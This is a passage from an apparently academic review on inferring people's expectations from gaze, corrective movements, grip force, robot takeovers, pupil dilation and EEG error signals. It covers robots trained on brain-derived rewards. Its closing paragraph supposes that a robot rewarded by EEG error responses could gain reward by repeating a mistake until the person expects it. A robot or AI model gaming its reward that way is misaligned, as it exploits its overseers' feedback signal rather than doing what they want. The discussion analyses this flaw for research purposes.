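Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that good cricket batsmen look ahead sooner. A cricket ball changes course at the bounce, and a batsman who is already looking there can use what he sees to adjust his stroke. In the experiment by Arthur and colleagues, the ball did not bounce, and its flight was entirely predictable once it had appeared. The players were also new to the task, and even those who guessed the side correctly had to get the racquet there in 0.4 seconds.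 Arthur and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

The choice of strategy also seems to depend on the set-up. *Prediction-based attention computing* reports another experiment in a virtual racquetball court, in which players looked near the middle on only 2.6% of trials, and 32 of the 36 looked on average towards the side from which the ball was more likely to come. An observer could have inferred most of these players' expectations from their gaze, but could not have done so for almost half of the players that Arthur and colleagues recorded.

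The players who looked at the middle of the wall hit fewer balls when the ball came from the less likely side, just as the guessers did. They had evidently learned which side to expect, and had prepared for it with their attention or their racquet arm while their eyes stayed in the centre. An observer would have been wrong to infer from their central gaze that they thought both sides equally likely.

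## Corrective actions: what a change of course says about the predicted result

Movements can reveal an expectation that gaze does not, especially when a person changes a movement partway through. Someone who slides a mug across a table and suddenly presses down on it has probably predicted that it would otherwise go over the edge.

Some corrective actions, like pressing down on the mug, have to rest on a prediction because they come before there is any error to see. The review *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* (Popa and Ebner, 2019) gives the example of saccades. The brain gets no feedback from the eyes during a saccade, yet it compensates for variations in the eyes' speed, and even for a blink, so that they still land in the right place.

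Other corrections respond to something the person has already seen or felt. A driver who drifts over a white line and steers back may not have predicted anything. Such corrections also lag behind the event that prompts them. *Neural Extrapolation of Motion for a Ball Rolling Down an Inclined Plane* (La Scaleia, Lacquaniti and Zago, 2014) gives the delay between seeing a moving object and adjusting the hand to it as 100 to 300 milliseconds. If a hand movement changes less than 100 milliseconds after an object swerves, the change cannot be a response to seeing the swerve.

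People also correct for an error on their next attempt. This learning shows how their expectations have changed.

### Working back from a correction to a prediction

In the simplest model, people correct a fixed share of the error they predict:

$$\Delta = k\,(y^{*} - \hat{y})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the correction, $y^{*}$ is the goal, and $\hat{y}$ is where the person predicts the movement will end if they change nothing. The gain, $k$, is the share of the predicted error that they correct.

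Suppose the person sliding the mug has a gain of 0.5. If they want it to travel 10 cm and predict that it will travel 12 cm, they pull it back by 1 cm. They make the same correction if they want it to travel 8 cm and predict 10 cm. An observer who knows only the gain and the correction can infer that the predicted distance was 2 cm more than the intended distance, but can't infer either distance.

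An observer who also knows the goal can turn the equation round:

$$\hat{y} = y^{*} - \frac{\Delta}{k}$$

If the goal is 10 cm and the correction is −1 cm, a person with a gain of 0.5, who corrects half of the predicted error, must have predicted 12 cm. Someone who corrects a quarter of the error must have predicted 14 cm, and someone who corrects all of it, 11 cm. An experimenter can measure the gain by moving the target during the movement. If the target jumps 1 cm further away and the correction changes by 0.5 cm, the gain is 0.5, as long as the jump does not alter where the person thinks the mug is heading.

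The lack of a correction is harder to interpret. The person may expect to succeed, think the error too small to bother with, or have no time left to act.

### Grip force and catch trials

People tighten their grip on an object before its weight pulls on their fingers. *The Role of Left Supplementary Motor Area in Grip Force Scaling* notes that they can apply a suitable force as soon as their fingertips touch it, without waiting for feedback. To do this, they must have some expectation of how heavy and slippery it is.

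Friction connects the grip to the expected weight. Someone who holds an object of mass $m$ between thumb and finger, and accelerates it upwards at $a$, has to press on each side with a force $F$ that satisfies

$$2\mu F \geq m\,(g + a)$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ is 0.8, a grip of 4 newtons is just enough to hold 0.65 kg still. But people usually grip a little harder than they need to. Someone who always adds 30% for safety, and grips with 4 newtons, expects the object to weigh only 0.50 kg.

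The safety margin depends on how cautious the person is, so the observer has to measure it separately, like the gain in the mug example. *The brain adjusts grip forces differently according to gravity and inertia* describes the right grip as a compromise between keeping hold of the object and not tiring the muscles. *Precision Grip Control while Walking Down a Stair Step* summarises an experiment by Westling and Johansson in which people gripped in proportion to an object's weight, and harder when its surface was more slippery.

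A tighter grip may also be a reflex. If someone tugs at an object in your hand, your fingers tighten whether or not you expected the tug. Researchers therefore look at timing. In *Preserved cerebellar functions despite structural degeneration in older adults*, 49 young adults, 77 older adults and 30 even older adults moved an object up and down while a sensor measured their grip. The researchers calculated how long before each peak in the load the grip peaked. A grip that peaks before the load does is hard to explain as a reaction to that peak.

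Even when a person's grip is well timed, its strength may reflect more than the load they expect. In *The effect of externally generated loading on predictive grip force modulation* (Witney and Wolpert, 2007), people held an object still in the right hand while either their own left hand or a motor put a load on it. Previous loading from either source made people grip harder in anticipation of the loads they produced themselves. They may have come to expect a stronger pull, or expected the same pull but wanted a larger safety margin.

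Another way to separate prediction from reaction is a catch trial, in which the experimenter leaves out something the person has learned to expect. *Stretching the skin immediately enhances perceived stiffness* reports an experiment in which a device stretched the skin of people's fingertips as they pressed on an object to judge its stiffness. On some presses the load stayed the same but the device did not stretch the skin, so any extra grip could not be a reaction to the stretch. Stretching the skin made people judge the object to be stiffer immediately, but their predictive grip increased only gradually.

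Catch trials are also common in force-field experiments, in which people reach for a target while holding the handle of a robot. The robot pushes the hand sideways, typically with a force proportional to the hand's speed. The hand veers off course at first but moves almost straight after practice. On a catch trial the robot does not push, and the hand veers in the opposite direction because the person is compensating for a force that is no longer there.

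The direction of that error shows that people do more than stiffen their arms. A stiff arm resists a push from any side, so a person could move straight without predicting which way the robot will push, but the hand would then also move straight when the push was missing. Popa and Ebner cite such experiments, by Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi among others, as compelling evidence that the brain learns to anticipate the consequences of its commands.

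An experimenter could also measure the expected force by having the robot hold the hand to a straight line and recording how hard the hand presses sideways. Suppose the robot has been pushing with 15 newtons for every metre per second of hand speed. At 0.4 metres per second, a person who has fully adapted would press back with 6 newtons. If they press with only 4.5 newtons, they may expect three-quarters of the real force, or expect all of it but compensate for only three-quarters.

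### Correcting a prediction that did not matter

A person's next attempt can reveal a failed prediction even when the last attempt succeeded. Popa and Ebner describe an experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer in which people moved a cursor to a target by hand while the computer rotated the cursor's path by a constant angle. After the first rotated trial, the researchers told them to aim to one side to make up for the rotation. They immediately hit the target, but over the following trials the cursor drifted away from it.

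The drift began when people were hitting the target, so missing it cannot have been the cause. The remaining possible cause was the difference between the direction the hand moved and the direction the cursor went. Researchers call this difference a sensory prediction error, and the automatic part of learning seems to respond to it whether or not the person has achieved the goal. This automatic response is therefore better evidence of what a person expects than most corrections are.

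These people knew about the rotation and could presumably have said that the cursor would go to the target, yet their hands adapted as if something had gone wrong. An observer who infers a person's prediction from this kind of learning may arrive at one that the person would not recognise as their own.

In later experiments, researchers asked people before each reach where they were aiming, and treated the difference between the stated aim and the actual endpoint as the automatic part. People adjusted their stated aim quickly, while the automatic part changed slowly and steadily. Patients with damage to the cerebellum who learned the aiming strategy, unlike healthy people, did not drift off target, which also suggests that the two processes are separate.

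### Catching balls under the wrong gravity

When people try to intercept a moving object, their timing can show which law of motion they expect it to follow. A ball that disappears from view 8 metres above the ground, falling at 8 metres per second, would take one second to land if there were no gravity. Someone who expected normal gravity would try to catch it after 0.70 seconds, which is 300 milliseconds too early. If gravity were twice as strong as normal, the same person would be too late.

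Bosco and colleagues used this reasoning in their experiment with fly balls on a screen. The 24 participants moved a fielder with a mouse and pressed a button when they thought the ball had reached his hand. During the ball's descent, the computer kept gravity normal, removed it or doubled it. Each person did two sessions about a month apart, in either order. In one the ball was always visible, and in the other it disappeared half a second after any change in gravity. Only half of the participants saw on the screen whether they had caught each ball. The table gives average timing errors in milliseconds, with a minus sign for pressing too early.

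| Gravity | Ball visible, no feedback | Ball visible, feedback | Ball hidden, no feedback | Ball hidden, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | −30 | −383 | −390 |
| Normal | −25 | 0 | −118 | −121 |
| Double | −22 | −3 | +65 | +55 |

When the ball was hidden, people pressed much too early without gravity and slightly too late with double gravity, as they would if they expected normal gravity. But they also pressed about 120 milliseconds early under normal gravity, which on its own would suggest that they expected balls to fall faster than they do. Comparing conditions is safer because it cancels out any general tendency to press early. Relative to normal gravity, people pressed about 265 milliseconds earlier without gravity and about 180 milliseconds later when it was doubled.

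Most of the early pressing under normal gravity came from the 12 people who had done the visible session first. The other 12 timed normal balls almost correctly, but pressed early without gravity and late when it was doubled. Their timing is the clearest evidence that people expect normal gravity. The first group, who had already watched the altered balls, were nearly correct with double gravity and early with normal gravity. Expecting faster falls could explain this, but it should also have made them press even earlier than the others when there was no gravity, and they did not. Bosco and colleagues suggest that this group combined what they had seen a month before with their existing knowledge of gravity.

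People usually used the mouse to move the fielder to roughly the right place well before the ball arrived, then made small corrections around the time they pressed the button. They tended to move him further out when there was no gravity and back when it was doubled, as if they had first placed him for normal gravity. These corrections were stronger when people could see the ball, so they were mostly responses to visual feedback. The first placement is therefore better evidence of what people expected than the later corrections, which show how they responded when the ball did something else.

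The task was difficult, and people caught fewer than 3% of the hidden balls in every condition. They may also have pressed the button out of habit, at a moment that suits ordinary falling objects, and that habit may not carry over to other tasks.

La Scaleia and colleagues tested whether people can allow for weaker acceleration when there is a visible reason for it. Fifteen people tried to punch a real ball as it fell off the end of a ramp with a slope of 30, 45 or 60 degrees. The ball accelerated at only 3.2 to 5.9 metres per second squared on the ramp, against 9.8 in free fall. People would punch too early if they expected free-fall acceleration on the ramp, and too late if they expected a constant speed. They were most accurate when they could see and hit the ball. When it stopped at the end of the ramp and they had to imagine the rest of its motion, they still judged its speed and arrival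 time fairly well. So they do not seem to apply one fixed expectation about gravity to every moving object.

### Estimating an internal model from brain activity

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, estimated a whole internal dynamics model by treating the goal as known. Two rhesus monkeys used a brain–machine interface to move a cursor to targets on a screen. The interface recorded activity from tens of neurons in the motor cortex and converted it into cursor movements using a formula chosen by the researchers. They therefore knew the real dynamics exactly, which is impossible with an arm.

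The monkeys saw the effects of their commands after a delay of about 100 milliseconds in one case and 133 in the other. Their commands pointed most accurately at the target when the researchers drew them from the cursor's current position, which the monkeys could not yet have seen. If the monkeys had corrected the cursor from where they last saw it, the commands would have pointed most accurately when drawn from that earlier position. They must instead have been predicting where the cursor was.

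Golub and colleagues then assumed that a monkey predicts the cursor's position and velocity step by step:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \tilde{A}\,\tilde{x}_{t-1} + \tilde{B}\,u_t + \tilde{b}$$

In this equation, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the predicted state of the cursor, $u_t$ is the recorded brain activity, and $\tilde{A}$, $\tilde{B}$ and $\tilde{b}$ make up the monkey's internal model. The real interface followed an equation of the same form with different numbers. The researchers assumed that the monkey always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is, and searched for the internal model that best fitted this assumption.

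On trials the researchers had not used for fitting, the estimated models explained about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). On some trials the cursor took a roundabout route even though, according to the monkey's estimated model, its commands pointed straight at the target throughout. The monkey was apparently making sensible corrections for a slightly different device. Reddy and colleagues later explained people's mistakes in Lunar Lander similarly.

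When the researchers scrambled the part of the brain activity that had no effect on the cursor, the estimated models no longer explained the errors. The original result therefore depended on a real pattern in that activity, rather than on a model flexible enough to find a straight path in any data. A simulation also showed that random variation in the neurons' firing was not enough to produce the result.

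The experiment gives less support to the equation's account of prediction. Golub and colleagues found that simpler models in which the monkey aims from the last cursor position it saw explained the errors about equally well. Most of the improvement came from $\tilde{B}$, the monkey's apparent belief about how its brain activity moves the cursor. The separate test of delays is therefore better evidence that the monkeys predicted the cursor's position.

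The method also failed when the researchers fitted it to the cursor's movements alone. The errors under the estimated model were then about as large as the real ones, or larger. Someone watching a person's hand or joystick sees only the movements, so they may be unable to estimate the person's internal model this way, even if they know the goal.

### Taking over from a robot

People also correct machines. Someone supervising a robot may grab its arm or take the controls when they think it is about to fail. Taking over suggests that they expected a worse result than they were willing to accept, but expecting a poor result, having a high standard and being cautious by temperament can all lead someone to do it.

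Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a person compares the action they would take themselves with the action they think the robot will take:

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid a_h) = \Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat{\pi}}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - c\Big)$$

$Q(s,a_h)$ is the value of the person's own action in the current state. The next term is the average value of the robot's action under $\hat{\pi}$, the person's forecast of what the robot will do. The constant $c$ is the effort of taking over. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, which is 0.5 when the result is 0 and 0.84 when it is 1.

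Korkmaz and Bıyık use the example of a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose that breaking a glass jar is a loss of 10, that knocking over a plastic one is a loss of 2, that the person could avoid either loss by taking over, and that $c$ is 1. A person who sees a 20% chance that the robot will hit the glass jar expects to lose 2 by letting it continue, and so does a person who is certain that it will hit the plastic jar. Both take over with a probability of 0.84, although their forecasts of the robot's behaviour are very different. A person who sees only a 10% chance that the robot will hit the glass jar, but finds it no trouble to take over ($c = 0$), is just as likely to do so.

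An observer can also learn from the moments when the person does nothing, since the result they predicted was presumably good enough. The person may still wince, but facial reactions are a separate kind of evidence. Korkmaz and Bıyık used moments with and without an intervention to fit two neural networks, one to the person's own way of doing the task and the other to their forecast of what the robot would do. In a study with 10 people who supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole, the model predicted takeovers better than a standard classifier did, and better than always predicting that the person would not intervene.

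That result shows that the model can predict takeovers, but the study did not compare the estimated forecasts with what people said they expected. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people's forecasts of the robot are accurate, which is the rational expectations assumption again. Their model also uses only the current state, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

People do seem to take the recent past into account. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three tasks. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress or begun to lose ground over the preceding steps, even though its actions just before a takeover were almost as good as at other times. When the researchers simulated human supervisors with a simple rule based on progress, six learning algorithms ranked in the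 same order as they did with real people's interventions.

This weakens the case for treating takeovers as evidence of a forecast, because a person can see that a robot is stuck without predicting anything. But they may also take over because they expect it to stay stuck, and the data fit both explanations. The measure of progress came from a program that had learned the task, and the people themselves may have judged the robot's progress differently.

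*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. If people decided whether to take over based only on the result they predicted, they should have taken over less often when the robot seemed competent. Perhaps people hold a robot to a higher standard when they expect more from it, in which case an early takeover might reflect a high opinion of the robot.

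Wang and colleagues use the timing of a correction to infer the person's goal. For each possible goal, their program calculates how likely a person with that goal would have been to step in at that moment. Timing helped the program identify the goal from the start of a correction, but did little to refine the estimate once the correction was over. Two of the program's inputs measure how well the robot's motion matches human expectations by comparing it with an efficient path to the goal. A person may want the robot to take that path without expecting it to, so these inputs cannot separate what the person wants from what they expect.

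Reaction time also makes takeovers harder to interpret. A robot arm moving at 30 cm per second travels 9 cm in 300 milliseconds, so by the time a person takes over, the situation that prompted them has changed. An observer has to look at what the robot was doing slightly earlier, and may not know how much earlier.

Showing people what the robot is going to do can reduce these uncertainties. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators wore a headset that displayed the planned path of the robot's gripper over the next 1.5 seconds and updated it every half-second. Operators could take over before a mistake happened, and the display kept showing what the robot would have done. When an operator released the controls, the researchers treated the latest plan as acceptable. Robots trained on these corrections succeeded more often than robots trained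 with an established method that used no preview, with average success rates of 70.3% against 44.0% for one type of control program and 76.9% against 57.8% for another.

With the preview, an observer knows which movement the operator expected when they took over, and can concentrate on why they rejected it. But the preview shows only where the gripper will go. The operator still has to predict whether it will pick up the carrot or knock it off the table, and a takeover does not show how likely they thought either result was.

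## Surprise in the pupil and the brain

An operator who lets a robot carry on without intervening may see it knock the carrot off the table. If this surprises them, they presumably thought it unlikely. Electrodes on their scalp could pick up a response within half a second, and their pupils might widen over the next second or two. An observer could try to estimate from these responses how likely the operator had thought the accident was.

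### Measuring surprise

Researchers use the word "surprise" for many quantities. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) identifies 18 mathematical definitions and proves under what conditions they are indistinguishable. Studies of the pupil and the brain mostly use surprisal, Bayesian surprise and reward prediction error.

The surprisal of an outcome $o$ depends only on $P(o)$, the probability the person gave it beforehand:

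$$I(o) = -\log_2 P(o)$$

Bayesian surprise compares the person's beliefs before and after the outcome:

$$D = \sum_h P(h \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid o)}{P(h)}$$

Each $h$ is a hypothesis about how the world works. Many researchers call $D$ information gain or belief updating.

Alexander and Brown, who study how the brain predicts outcomes, give a formula for the reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V' - V$$

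Here $r$ is the reward the person has just received, $V$ is the value they expected beforehand, $V'$ is the value they now expect from what comes next, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to $V'$. If nothing of value follows, the error is $r - V$.

Suppose someone puts nine white balls and one black ball in a bag, draws one without looking, and will put it back afterwards. The probability of drawing the black ball is 0.1, so the surprisal if they draw it is 3.3 bits. The person already knew what was in the bag, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. They gain or lose nothing whichever colour they draw, so the reward prediction error is also zero. The table shows how these figures change if money is at stake or the person is unsure what the bag contains.

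| What the person knows before drawing a black ball | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Reward prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball in ten is black, and no money is at stake | 3.3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| One ball in ten is black, and drawing it wins £10 | 3.3 bits | 0 | +£9 |
| One ball in ten is black, and drawing it costs £10 | 3.3 bits | 0 | −£9 |
| Either one or nine of the ten are black, with equal probability, and no money is at stake | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 |

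In the last case the black ball is less unexpected, but the person learns more from it. Their probability that the bag is mostly black rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Working back from a response to a probability

Suppose that a response $y$ follows surprisal in a straight line, with a baseline $a$ and an increase of $c$ for each bit. An observer who has measured $a$ and $c$ can then calculate the probability the person gave to the outcome:

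$$y = a + c\,I(o), \qquad P(o) = 2^{-(y-a)/c}$$

If a person's pupils widen by 1% after any event and by another 1% for each bit of surprisal, a widening of 4.3% means the person gave the outcome a probability of about 0.1.

If only two outcomes were possible, the person must have given the other one a probability of 0.9, so the observer knows their whole expectation. With more outcomes, the observer doesn't know how the person divided the remaining 0.9. If a robot surprises a user by dropping a cup, the user may have expected it to put the cup on the shelf, put it on the table or keep holding it. With six possible outcomes, the same response fits both a user who gave one of the others a probability of 0.9 and a user who gave each of the other five 0.18. The observer could measure the user's responses to the other outcomes to learn the rest, but the user's expectations may change in the meantime.

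An error of one bit in the estimated surprisal doubles or halves the estimated probability. If the person thought an outcome 10% likely, the estimate would be 5% or 20%, and the observer would still conclude that the person expected something else. But if the person thought the outcome 90% likely, overestimating the surprisal by one bit would give 45%, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the person was undecided.

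### Why pupils widen

A common explanation for the link between surprise and the pupil involves noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that a small group of cells in the brainstem, the locus coeruleus, releases across the brain. If the light stays constant, the pupil may widen as these cells become more active. O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, note that researchers disagree about how strong the relationship between their activity and pupil size is. In one theory, noradrenaline signals uncertainty about the state of the world, and in another it resets a person's expectations when the world seems to have changed. Harris and colleagues, who found that players' pupils responded to unexpected bounces, cite earlier work in which Lawson and colleagues showed that noradrenaline plays a role in signalling surprise.

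The pupil reacts slowly. Its response to a brief event usually peaks after about a second, but researchers have found effects of prediction errors from half a second to six seconds after an outcome. In *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, people's pupils widened more for unexpected images than for expected ones. The difference began after about 600 milliseconds but was significant only between 1.5 and 2.8 seconds. If a robot has done several things by then, an observer may not know which one surprised the person.

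Many other things change pupil size. Bright light shrinks the pupil, while mental effort and arousal widen it. Attention may also matter. The unexpected images had no significant effect when people were attending to something else, but the difference between the two conditions was not reliable. Blinks also leave gaps in the data, which researchers have to fill with estimates.

The value of an outcome also seems to affect the pupil. Pupils usually widen more when people learn they made a mistake than when they learn they were right. But when van Slooten and colleagues had people learn which options were more rewarding, their pupils were smaller two to three seconds after results that were worse than expected.

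### Separating surprise from learning

Unexpected events often change people's beliefs, so surprisal and Bayesian surprise tend to rise together. O'Reilly and colleagues separated them by telling people which unexpected events they could ignore. Seventeen people looked as quickly as possible at dots that appeared one at a time on a circle. In each run of 10 to 20 trials, most dots appeared close together and had the same colour. A new colour signalled that a new run had started, usually in a different part of the circle. A quarter of the dots were grey and could appear anywhere, and people knew that these gave no information about later dots.

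A grey dot on the far side of the circle was therefore unexpected but gave people no reason to change their expectations. The first dot in a new colour was often just as unexpected, but people could also use it to predict where the next ones would appear. They seem to have followed these instructions. After a grey dot they took 408 milliseconds on average to reach the next target, compared with 402 for expected targets in general, so they had probably not shifted their expectations towards the grey dot.

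The researchers used a model of an ideal learner to calculate the surprisal of each dot and how much it should have changed people's predictions. Pupils widened more when surprisal was higher, between 540 and 908 milliseconds after the dot appeared, but were smaller when the dot should have changed predictions more, between 730 and 1,240 milliseconds. The pattern was very similar in a second experiment, where 18 people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and judged the angle of striped patches of equal brightness. The colour of the dots and eye movements therefore can't easily explain the result.

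O'Reilly and colleagues had not expected learning to have a negative effect. Their explanation is that a change usually leaves people unsure what will happen next, but in this experiment the first dot of a new run also showed them where the new run was. Uncertainty, rather than learning itself, may therefore widen the pupil in most learning experiments.

Zénon proposes the opposite relationship in *Eye pupil signals information gain* (2019), arguing that pupils widen in proportion to how much people update their beliefs. He objects that O'Reilly and colleagues assumed people learned nothing from the grey dots. The reaction times support the assumption that people learned nothing about where the next dot would appear, but people could still have learned something else, such as how often grey dots appear.

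Researchers later tested Zénon's idea on two more tasks and found a different relationship in each. In one, 24 people saw a square or a diamond and predicted whether a striped patch would lean left or right. Each shape was followed by the same direction on 80% of trials. As in the experiment with dots, pupils were larger after patches with higher surprisal and smaller after patches that should have changed people's beliefs more. Unlike in that experiment, the effect of learning came first. It began almost immediately and lasted about a second, while the effect of surprisal began after half a second and continued to the end of the three-second recording.

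In the other task, 47 people looked at letters on green backgrounds and picked out occasional numbers and other colours. Some letters appeared with a particular shade of green more often than others did. They then judged whether various letters and shades had usually gone together, and heard a tone that indicated whether they were right. This time their pupils widened more when there was more to learn, and surprisal had no detectable effect.

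In an early version of the analysis, the researchers suggested that the direction depended on whether people's average uncertainty rose or fell during the task. They later withdrew this explanation because the tasks differed in too many other ways. For example, people saw the result in one task and heard it in the other, and seeing a new image can make the pupil shrink. Fleischmann and colleagues, who used two listening tasks, also found that pupils widened more when people had more to learn.

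An observer therefore can't assume that a person whose pupils widen has changed their mind. The link with surprisal is somewhat more consistent, but it was absent in the task with letters, so an observer would have to measure it for the task in question before using it to estimate a probability. The evidence on lasting learning is mixed. In the first of two experiments in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, the pupil's response to an unexpected result did not predict whether people remembered it, but the second found some evidence of a link (p = 0.027).

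O'Reilly and colleagues and the researchers who studied the two later tasks calculated what an ideal learner would believe. Fitting a model to a person's own predictions is a better way to find out what that person believes. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, people predicted which side the next tone would come from, and the researchers used such a model to estimate each person's beliefs. Pupil size before the tone varied with the strength of the person's belief, and the change in size after the tone varied with the tone's surprisal.

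### Error signals in the brain

The brain responds faster than the pupil. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp with electrodes. A single response is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so researchers average many trials to find its typical shape.

Error-related potentials are brain responses to mistakes made by the person, another person or a machine. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) describe the timing of these responses in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*. When people make a mistake in a choice task, the voltage over the front and centre of the head dips about 80 milliseconds later. A larger positive wave follows further back on the head, 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake. When people learn about a mistake from feedback, a similar dip, the feedback-related negativity, occurs 200 to 300 milliseconds after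 the feedback.

The P300 is a positive wave that typically peaks about 300 milliseconds or more after an unexpected or important event. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, earlier studies linked the part of the wave towards the back of the head to surprisal and the part towards the front to Bayesian surprise. If this holds in general, an observer could distinguish an outcome that a person merely thought unlikely from one that changed their beliefs. This pattern also fits brain scans by O'Reilly and colleagues, in which surprisal was associated with activity in the parietal cortex, near the back of the head, and belief updating with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front.

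The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that two brain-scanning studies linked part of the anterior cingulate to updating, while another linked it to surprise. The study that linked it to surprise found no region that responded to updating alone.

### Whether the brain responds to bad outcomes or unexpected ones

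Researchers disagree about what the feedback-related negativity measures. Some think it reflects a signed reward prediction error, so the dip is larger when a result is worse than expected and smaller when it is better. Others think it reflects an unsigned error, so a surprising result has the same effect whether it is better or worse than expected.

An experimenter can test the two accounts by comparing responses to the black ball when it wins £10 and when it loses £10. The draw is equally unlikely in both cases, but the reward prediction error is +£9 for the win and −£9 for the loss, so only a signed response would differ between them. Testing only the losing case would not distinguish the accounts, because making a loss less likely increases both its surprisal and the size of the negative error.

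Alexander and Brown's model supports the unsigned account. In the model, the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, learns to predict the results of actions and responds when a result differs from the prediction, whether it is better or worse. *The Role of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex in Prediction Error* describes how theories of the anterior cingulate have broadened from detection of mistakes to detection of any difference between expected and observed events.

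A response could also be unsigned at one moment and signed at another. In the task with striped patches, people's pupils were at first larger after any unlikely patch, whether or not they had predicted it correctly. Two and a half seconds after the patch appeared, pupil size also depended on whether the prediction had been correct, but only for unlikely patches. In the task with letters, pupils widened more after mistakes than after correct answers about a second after the tone (5.0% against 2.2%), but the difference had reversed by the end of the recording.

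The dispute matters because a signed response would depend on what the person wanted as well as what they expected. An observer who saw a strong response to a robot's action might not be able to tell whether the person was very surprised by a small setback or slightly surprised by a serious one.

Most experiments with robots do not help to show whether the brain is responding to surprise or to dislike, because the robot's unexpected actions are also unwelcome. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guided a robot arm through positions where it becomes difficult to control. People preferred the control method that made the arm more predictable, and their error-related potentials were weaker with it. They may have responded less because they could predict the arm better or because they liked what it did.

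### Detecting an error from a single response

A robot can't wait for an average over many trials before correcting itself, so researchers train a program on short stretches of EEG labelled by whether the robot made a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used two-second stretches, kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, and trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that each stretch contained an error-related potential. The network's accuracy was usually between 70% and 90%.

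Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 articles on robots that work with people, in which average accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. These figures may be less impressive than they look, because the robot made mistakes on 20% to 35% of trials in most of the experiments. A program that never reported a mistake would have been right on 65% to 80% of trials in those experiments.

Even an accurate program gives many false alarms if mistakes are rare. Suppose that a robot makes a mistake on 20% of trials, and that the program correctly classifies 80% of the mistakes and 80% of the correct actions. When it reports a mistake, the probability that there was one is only

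$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

These accuracies also measure how well the program detects the robot's mistakes, not how well it detects the person's expectations. If someone expects a mistake and is not surprised by it, the program may find no response, and the researchers will count this as a missed detection.

The program may also learn to recognise something other than a person's judgement. In *Evaluating robotic actions* (2025), people watched a surgical robot and judged its performance with the help of small lights, which stayed on when it performed badly and went off when it performed well. The researchers acknowledge that the lights may have affected the brain responses.

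### Robots and cursors that respond to error signals

Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, used error signals to steady a computer cursor. Four people with spinal cord injuries controlled the cursor through electrodes implanted in the motor cortex, which give a much clearer signal than an electrode cap. The researchers counted any movement away from the target as an error and trained a program to recognise the brain activity that went with these errors. The program did better than a rule that always chose the more common label.

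Three of the participants then used the program while controlling the cursor. Whenever the program detected an error, it cut the cursor's speed by 70%. One person improved on every measure. Another hit more targets but did not steer straighter. The third, who had hit nearly all the targets without help, improved on only some measures. All three found the task easier.

The brain activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away from the target. In three of the four people, the activity just before an error resembled the activity during the error. Gontier and colleagues suggest that people may have predicted that the cursor would go off course. But the activity just before an error also contained less information about where the person wanted the cursor to go. So the brain may have sent a less clear command that caused the error, without the person predicting it.

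Most work with robots uses EEG caps. Achanccaray and colleagues report these results, all from laboratories:

| Task | Average accuracy of error detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot learns which action a person's gesture calls for | up to 87.2% | It learned better when detection was more accurate |
| Person guesses from a robot's gaze which of three objects it has chosen | 81.8% | Correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% |
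| Virtual wheelchair avoids obstacles | 78.6% | It planned a new route when it detected an error signal |
| Robot arm learns a route to a target, with visual feedback | 60% | Learning settled after about nine rounds |
| Person corrects a robot's choice of where to drill | 54% | The robot reached the correct target 97.3% of the time |

In the drilling task, the person also made hand gestures, which the robot detected from muscle activity. Error detection was only 54% and only two people took part in that test, so the gestures probably account for much of the success.

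*Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a wheelchair user to help the chair avoid obstacles. One uses error-related potentials, which occur without effort, and the other uses the brain's response to flickering images, which the user has to look at deliberately. Achanccaray and colleagues report that error-related potentials led to more task success but less user engagement.

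Kim used error-related potentials to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past four obstacles. At each step, the arm received a reward of

$$r = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the person's brain had responded to an error. Kim combined this with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It succeeded in 54% with a detailed reward that Kim had designed by hand, and in none with only the reward for success and the penalty for collisions.

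Kim replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment, as did a related paper, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025). The results suggest that a robot can learn from an unreliable error signal. But because these people never saw the simulated arm, the results are not evidence that it learned how they would have wanted it to move.

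Kim's formula uses the brain's response as a measure of how bad an action was. If the response instead reflects how unexpected the action was, the robot would lose reward for a pleasant surprise and gain reward by repeating a mistake until the person came to expect it.

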